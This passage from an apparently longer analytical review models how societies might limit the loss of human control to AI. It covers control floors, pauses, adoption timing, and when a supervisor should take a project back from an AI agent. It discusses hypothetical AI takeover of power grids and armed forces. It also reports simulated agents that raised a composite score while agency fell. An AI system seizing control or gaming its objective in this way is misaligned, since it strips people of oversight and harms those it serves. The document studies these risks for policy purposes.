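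The recommendation doesn't include numbers, but the earlier example of a five-member committee shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose every decisive coalition must include at least one person. A committee of three people and two AI systems meets this rule because the AI systems can't reach three votes alone, but a committee of two people and three AI systems doesn't. A stricter rule, that people must make up at least half of every minimal coalition, would reject both committees, because one person and two AI systems can carry a motion in the first.

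Under these rules, nobody has to decide how many scheduling decisions equal one decision to go to war. Groom and colleagues similarly suggest separate targets for habitats that can't replace one another, so that a lost woodland might require new woodland elsewhere. But even the strictest voting threshold would not detect an AI system that controlled the agenda.

### A composite score that went wrong

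The most detailed recent attempt to turn such thresholds into formulas is about jobs and income rather than decisions. In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) proposes a score for how automation affects people, calculated by multiplying measures of agency, wellbeing and economic stability. The score falls to zero if any one measure does, which is meant to prevent gains in one from making up for the collapse of another.

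To avoid a clash with symbols already in use here, let $m$ be the hours of work automated per worker each week, $s$ the share of those hours that workers gain for family and rest, $e$ the share of the workforce with jobs, and $I$ a measure of income. Agency is then

$$A=\left[1-(1-s)\frac{m}{55}\right]e\,I.$$

The 55 is the number of hours a week left on working days after sleep, travel and personal care. $I$ equals 1 if wages are at or above a living wage, and falls in proportion if they are lower.

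For example, suppose automation takes over 20 hours of a 40-hour week, workers keep 10 percent of the freed time, and 95 percent of the workforce has jobs. With Kandasamy's inputs, wages fall to 85 percent of a living wage and agency is 0.54. If workers keep 70 percent of the freed time, agency rises to 0.72.

Kandasamy derives three thresholds from the score: a ceiling on companies' automated hours, a minimum level of redistribution that governments would have to ensure, and a minimum level of employment. The redistribution threshold is the value of $s$ below which any automation lowers the score. Estimates of this threshold aren't ready for use in regulation. The paper gives a value of about 0.42 for a country like the United States, but its own formula and listed inputs give 0.24. The formula also leaves out how the first hours of automation affect free time. Including that effect lowers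 the threshold to about 0.20 if workers divide the freed time equally between family and rest.

The simulations are more useful. Kandasamy trained learning agents that represented government, industry and the population, and rewarded them only for raising the composite score. In the version based on the United States, the agents automated 30 to 40 hours of work a week. Wellbeing more than doubled because people had so much free time. Agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75, as wages dropped below the living wage. The composite score still rose to between 1.4 and 1.7, compared with 1.05 to 1.15 for agents that followed the paper's formulas.

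Multiplying the components didn't prevent this because it protects a component only when it is close to zero. Far from zero, a 30 percent loss of agency is acceptable whenever wellbeing rises by more than 43 percent. The additive model has the same weakness.

Kandasamy concludes that governments should enforce the redistribution threshold separately from the score. This is a good argument for separate floors, but redistribution may be the wrong variable to put a floor on. In the agency formula, redistributing time doesn't raise wages. With the listed inputs and 35 automated hours, agency would be only 0.56 even if workers kept all their freed time. A government that wanted to protect agency would do better to put a floor on agency itself.

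Even then, it would protect something different from $h$. A society in which everyone had a well-paid job carrying out an AI system's instructions could score perfectly on agency, while comfortable retirees who governed themselves would score close to zero because so few had jobs.

### What if the floor is already out of reach?

A strict minimum on control can't be used to choose between plans when all of them violate it. In the earlier example, control falls by 7 percent a year without AI, dropping below half its starting level after 10 years, and by 5 percent a year with AI, dropping below half after 14. Neither plan meets a permanent 50 percent minimum, so the model has no solution, even though people keep more control for longer with AI.

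Climate policy has reached this point. The UN Environment Programme reported in September 2026 that warming will exceed 1.5 degrees within the next few years (Lawyers for Climate Action, *Approaching 1.5°C from above*). In *Keeping to 1.5C of warming is no longer possible*, Tubiana (2026) writes that current emissions will use up the remaining carbon budget in about three years and argues for limiting how far warming exceeds the target.

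A limit can still guide policy after it has been exceeded. The climate scientist Carl-Friedrich Schleussner told Carbon Brief that treating 1.5 degrees of warming as the long-term limit guards against governments weakening their targets. According to the University of Exeter, a world that exceeds 1.5 degrees and then returns to it will be more damaged than one that never exceeded it, but will generally face lower risks than one that stays above.

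For human control, this suggests a second rule after a breach, such as returning to the floor as quickly as possible. Suppose control has fallen to 45 percent and society stops using AI. With ordinary recovery of 2 percent a year, control returns to 50 percent in about 5 years, or 10 if recovery itself requires control. Starting from 10 percent, it takes 29 years with ordinary recovery and 110 if recovery requires control. If control cannot recover at all, a rule that still banned AI would give up AI's benefits without restoring any control.

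Quagraine, Lynas and Ellis (2026) argue in *Nature* for setting targets for clean energy instead of temperature, because clean energy targets are easier to act on. For AI, a government could require that officials be able to override automated decisions in every agency by a certain date. It could act on that target directly, which it can't do with $h$. But if officials never used that power, the government might meet the target and still lose control.

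### The temptation to break it

When the floor on control binds, the planner must give up something valuable just when breaking the rule would be easiest. After 13.9 years of AI, the planner with logarithmic utility can stop, with a utility of 7.39, or break the floor and continue to year 40, with an expected utility of 7.70. The difference is equivalent to a permanent 37 percent rise in consumption, even after counting the additional extinction risk. Because the floor doesn't change the planner's preferences, the planner would choose to remove it.

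Faster growth gives people more to gain from lowering the minimum level of control, though the reasons for having a minimum may not have changed. If AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, one more year of growth with control at the minimum is worth about 20 percent of consumption, instead of 2.6 percent.

Companies are even more tempted than the planner, since each bears only a small part of the loss of control it causes. Enforcement would have to come from institutions that people still control. A 50 percent floor doesn't guarantee this, since the half that people keep might cover schools and parks, while AI systems run the courts and inspect the data centers. Human control over enforcement therefore needs its own, much higher floor.

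A high shadow price also rewards people who find ways to use AI without losing control. If a new method of human review cut the erosion rate from 5 to 4 percent, society could use AI for 17.3 years under the same floor, which would be worth about 9 percent of consumption to the planner with logarithmic utility. A company would have a reason to develop the method only if it expected the floor to hold. If it could get the floor lowered, it would probably spend its money on lobbying instead.

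## What if loss of control is uncertain or permanent?

Under simple erosion, people lose control slowly enough to see it happening. They could also lose it suddenly and permanently, for example if AI systems seized a country's power grid and armed forces. A planner faces much the same problem if they know that a point of no return exists but not where it is, because they might cross it in any further year of AI.

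Suppose that each year of full AI use carries a probability λ that people permanently lose all control. The chance that they still have it after $T$ years is

$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

This is the formula for $h$ under simple erosion, with λ in place of the erosion rate κ. The calculations below are again original illustrations using Jones's inputs, and every value of λ is an assumption.

### The same number with a different meaning

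In the linear additive form, control is worth φ if people have it and nothing if they don't, so its expected value is $\varphi e^{-\lambda T}$. The planner can read $h$ as the probability that people are still in control, so every earlier result for the linear form still holds. With λ at 5 percent, φ = 0.5 and the value of life held at six, the planner runs AI for 41.2 years. If control erodes gradually, people then make 13 percent of decisions. If it is lost suddenly, they have a 13 percent chance of making all decisions and an 87 percent chance of making none. The linear planner considers these two cases equally good, though many people wouldn't.

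Under the logarithmic form, losing all control is infinitely bad, so any positive λ rules out AI. If people would keep some decisions after a takeover, the answer depends on how many. With λ at 5 percent and φ = 0.5, the planner runs AI for about 44 years if people would keep 10 percent of decisions, and not at all if they would keep 5 percent. Nobody could predict the aftermath that precisely, so the logarithmic form isn't much use here.

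When control can be lost suddenly, it is also valuable to keep checking whether people still have it. The linear planner who chose 41.2 years had to commit in advance. If the planner can instead check each year, it stops after about 25 years if people are still in control, because they still have all of that control to lose. If they lose control before then, the planner continues to year 45, because there is no control left to protect.

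That last step assumes that someone could still switch the AI off in year 45, which is odd if people have lost control. If nobody could, losing control would be as bad as extinction in Jones's static model, where AI that runs forever leads to certain extinction. The planner then solves Jones's original problem with an annual risk of $\delta+\lambda$ instead of δ. Even a λ of 0.5 percent cuts AI use from 40 years to 6.7, and above about 0.67 percent the planner would not use AI at all. The control weight φ does not affect this result. A model with calendar time would give a less severe result, because people would enjoy the years before extinction.

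### A limit on the chance of losing control

A control floor needs a new form when control is all or nothing. The planner can set a largest tolerable chance of permanent loss, α, and require

$$1-e^{-\lambda T}\le\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\le\frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{\lambda}.$$

The table shows the most AI use that this permits, in years at full intensity.

| Tolerated chance of loss, α | λ = 0.5% | λ = 2% | λ = 5% |
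|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 139 | 34.7 | 13.9 |
| 10% | 21.1 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 2 percent, tolerating a 10 percent chance of loss allows 5.3 years of AI, and tolerating 1 percent allows half a year. The planner with γ = 2 wants only 4.5 years, so the 10 percent limit doesn't affect that planner. A tolerance of zero rules out AI at any positive λ, however small, and giving control strict priority has the same problem.

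The 13.9 years in the first row is the same cap that a 50 percent floor produced under gradual erosion. There, the floor meant that people must keep half of today's decisions, which sounds moderate. Here, it means accepting a 50 percent chance that people never decide anything again, which sounds reckless. Anyone choosing a floor needs to know which of these it means.

Like slack, the limit has to cover the whole future. A government that allowed itself another 10 percent chance of loss every 5.3 years would reach a 55 percent total chance of loss after 40 years. If the government knows λ, surviving the first 5.3 years does not change its estimate of the risk over the next 5.3.

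If λ is uncertain, survival is evidence about its value. Suppose λ is equally likely to be zero or 4 percent a year. A 10 percent limit on the probability of losing control then allows 5.6 years. If people are still in control at the end, the probability that λ is 4 percent has fallen from 50 to 44 percent, which is only a weak reason to relax the limit.

### What is it worth to know κ first?

A planner who doesn't know how fast AI erodes control might do better to find out before deciding. We can quantify this using the earlier case of gradual erosion and the form with two logarithmic terms, with φ = 0.6 and κ equally likely to be zero or 10 percent.

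Welfare in this form is linear in κ, so a planner who decides without knowing κ acts as if it equals its average, 5 percent. A planner who learns κ first can base the decision on its actual value.

| | Years of AI use | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without knowing κ | 14.3 | 6.07 |
| Learns that κ is zero | 40 | 6.70 |
| Learns that κ is 10% | 0 | 6.00 |
| Average over the two answers | – | 6.35 |

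Knowing κ adds 0.28 to expected welfare, equivalent to a certain, permanent 33 percent rise in consumption. Without this knowledge, the planner chooses 14.3 years, which is far too short if AI doesn't affect control and far too long if it does. A study that was right four times out of five would provide just under half of the welfare gain from knowing κ.

At a discount rate of 2 percent, the planner should be willing to wait up to about 80 years. Waiting gives up very little, because using AI blind raises welfare only from 6.00 to 6.07. At γ = 2, the gain from learning shrinks to about 4 percent of consumption, yet the longest acceptable wait rises to more than a century because blind use is then worth almost nothing.

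The static model allows waits this long mostly because it leaves out growth outside AI and doesn't count deaths during the wait as a loss. If the planner cared only about people alive today and 2.5 percent of them died each year, the longest acceptable wait would fall to about 36 years.

Waiting may also be a poor way to learn κ. If κ can be observed only when people use AI, a planner could allow its use for one year, measure how much control people had lost, and then stop or continue. Expected welfare is then 6.34, almost as high as if the planner had known κ from the start, and higher than the 6.29 from waiting ten years to learn it. This assumes that one year of data is enough to tell a 10 percent loss from none, which is optimistic because $h$ is hard to measure.

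A trial year is much less useful against sudden loss. If λ, rather than κ, is either zero or 10 percent, a year without a sudden loss lowers the probability that AI is dangerous only from 50 to 47.5 percent. Ten such years lower it to 27 percent, but a planner who starts a ten-year trial accepts a 32 percent chance of permanently losing control during it.

### Slow adoption while evidence comes in

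*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies learning in a more realistic economy, where different sectors can adopt AI at different times. Each sector uses either an old technology of quality $Q_O$ or a new one whose quality, $Q_N$, improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. Society initially assigns probability μ to a disaster coming, and if one is coming, it arrives at a yearly rate λ. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls. When a disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology has probability η of being unable to switch back to the old one.

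A sector should adopt once

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by the present value of what it would lose. Here $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the two technologies, ρ is the discount rate and $d$ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output. (The original writes δ for $d$ and includes a productivity factor, set to 1 here as in its simulation.)

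Sectors where a disaster would do little harm adopt first. The others follow as μ falls and the new technology's productivity advantage grows, so adoption starts slowly and typically speeds up later. Acemoglu and Lensman simulate this with a 20 percent initial chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, causes damage of one to five times output, and has a 50 percent chance of leaving a sector stuck with the new technology. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

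Their most surprising result is that faster growth can call for slower adoption, because the damage grows along with the technology's quality. At their discount rate of 4 percent, a stream of damage that grows at 2.6 percent has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage, while one that grows at 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times as much as its first year's. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less to the total. At first, though, the faster-growing technology is adopted sooner. Their condition, solved with their numbers, has the first sectors adopting it after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower-growing one. Adoption of the slower-growing technology moves ahead only after about 22 years.

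Whether faster growth speeds up adoption depends on how damage is modeled. It does in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), where damages stay fixed as the technology improves. It also does if damages are smaller than the output of the sector that causes them.

### What changes if the damage is lost control?

Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation that harms democracy, but they measure damages in goods, so applying their model to lost control means measuring that loss in goods too. By the earlier conversion, losing all control at φ = 0.5 is as bad as a 39 percent cut in consumption. Damage of that size is small in their model, so faster growth should speed up adoption. Their paradox applies to lost control only if people think living without control is worse than losing everything the new technology produces.

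The assumption that damage grows with the technology fits the additive model, in which richer people value control more. However, evidence on environmental goods suggests that this value rises more slowly than the model implies.

Reversibility has a larger effect. In their model, people respond to a disaster by moving every sector that isn't stuck back to the old technology. If the disaster is itself the loss of control, nobody can order that switch, so η is effectively 1 in every sector. Raising η from one half to 1, with their other numbers unchanged, delays full adoption by a further 10 to 12 years.

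The order in which sectors adopt AI also matters. Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and a uniform tax can delay them but can't change which sectors go first. A social media platform might profit from the uses of AI that most harm democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bars the rest from using the new technology until it has a safer record. To protect human control, the barred sectors would have to include the ones people need to reverse course, such as courts, elections and the agencies that regulate AI.

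Their model assumes that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt. They note that early adoption might increase the risk or teach people more about it. If it teaches people more, a few sectors should experiment first. Caution can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024), who also studies the best pace of AI adoption when harms are uncertain, cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

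### What could a pause achieve?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner waits for information. A pause could also give people time to make AI safer. Houlden's extension of Jones's model adds this possibility and 2 percent growth when AI isn't running.

The background growth alone has a large effect in some cases. With nearly logarithmic utility and Jones's original inputs, the planner uses AI for 15 years instead of 37. In another case, the planner gives up AI altogether. The background growth hardly matters when AI raises growth a great deal.

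Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, when AI would raise growth to 30 percent. The pause raises welfare only if utility has low curvature and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent, and the losses are around 0.4 percent. When the planner can choose the length of the pause, and each year of it cuts the risk by 10 percent, a long pause is best in some cases. A five-year pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent.

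In August 2025, Houlden added a correction to the table of optimal pauses. The original code had settled on local optima and missed better solutions. With new code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases. The original table is still in the post, and readers who rely on it will underestimate the case for a pause.

People could also use a pause to protect control by building institutions that can review and reverse AI decisions. Suppose κ starts at 5 percent and this work lowers it by a tenth each year of the pause. In the form with two logarithmic terms, with φ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 2 percent, the best pause is about 17 years. By then κ is 0.9 percent, and the planner runs AI for 37 years instead of 20. This illustration assumes that the work succeeds and that control doesn't erode in the meantime. It also leaves out the people who die during the pause.

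### The people who can't wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on those deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than people might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The simplest version is a short calculation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If advanced AI kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching AI that kills everyone with probability $x$ therefore increases life expectancy if

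$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below 97 percent.

Waiting can still make sense if it makes the launch safer. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best delay is eight months. Discounting the future at 3 percent lengthens these delays to 11.3 and 2.6 years. An earlier launch is better when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting reduces the risk only a little.

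Loss of control has little effect on this calculation, because a life 35 times as long outweighs even a large drop in quality. Bostrom allows life after the launch to be better or worse than life today. If people permanently lose control and this makes each year half as good, the tolerable extinction risk falls only from 97 to 94 percent. If each year is a tenth as good, it is still 71 percent. The 94 and 71 percent figures apply Bostrom's formula to a case the paper doesn't consider.

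This does not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, while a permanent loss of control would mostly affect people who don't yet exist. He leaves them for future work and warns that other factors matter to which timing is best overall. Second, the 1,400 years depend on AI systems continuing to provide the medicine, and people who had lost control could not insist on it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent under present circumstances.

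Bostrom's treatment of testing is more useful for a planner who cares about control. Researchers can test a system repeatedly once it exists, so the planner needs a policy for responding to each result instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, with the technology five years away, the expected pause before launch is about five months if the system's true starting risk is 1 percent and 5.6 years if it is 99 percent. Compared with deciding without tests, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Bostrom therefore favors moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing while researchers can study it.

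A pause might also reduce the human control it is meant to protect. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful apparatus that pushes society toward totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a higher risk of a coup. In the growth model, these dangers would lower $h$ during the pause and shorten its optimal length.

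### When to take back control of one project

A policy that responds to evidence needs a rule for when people should step in. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) works one out for a single project, such as software that either a person or an AI agent can develop.

The model's state variables include the quality of the project, who is in charge, and the recent history of incidents. An incident can be a false belief about the project or an action that the AI shouldn't or can't take. Each incident makes others more likely for a while, because the AI builds on its own mistakes. Another state variable, which the supervisor can't see, measures how far the AI's recommendations have drifted from what it would normally advise.

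While a person is in charge, the supervisor chooses how to work and how carefully to check the AI's contributions. Checking makes one incident less likely to lead to another, but it costs money. The supervisor also chooses how urgently to hand the project over or take it back. The switch then happens at a random time, sooner on average if the urgency is higher. The goal is to maximize the value of progress and the final product, minus the costs of operation, checking, handovers and instability.

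Yan and colleagues first checked whether incidents cluster. In records of coding agents, models that used the incident history predicted later errors better than models that didn't, though the test covered only 52 incidents. The team then trained a policy in simulation. It did better than leaving either the AI or a person in charge throughout, and it took control from the AI after a run of incidents and gave it back after a quiet period.

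The optimal amount of human control depends heavily on the inputs. In projects that started under AI control, people were in charge 0.9 percent of the time when incidents had half their normal tendency to trigger others, 46 percent at the normal level and 74 percent at 1.5 times that level. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the human share from 76 to 14 percent. Higher handover fees made whoever started in charge more likely to stay in charge.

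Human control has only instrumental value in this model, so cheaper or safer AI would reduce the human share toward zero without this counting as a loss. The model also assumes that the supervisor notices incidents promptly and can always recover the project eventually. Yan and colleagues say that emergencies may need an immediate override, which they don't model.

None of this transfers directly to a whole society, where no supervisor stands outside the system and people may not notice that they have lost control. A modeler could adapt the framework by adding a state in which AI is in charge and the rate of switching back is zero. Every period under AI control would then carry some chance of entering that state. This chance is the λ of the growth model, and recent incidents would be evidence that it had risen. The supervisor would have reason to step in earlier than under Yan and colleagues'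 policy, because it might be unable to take over later.
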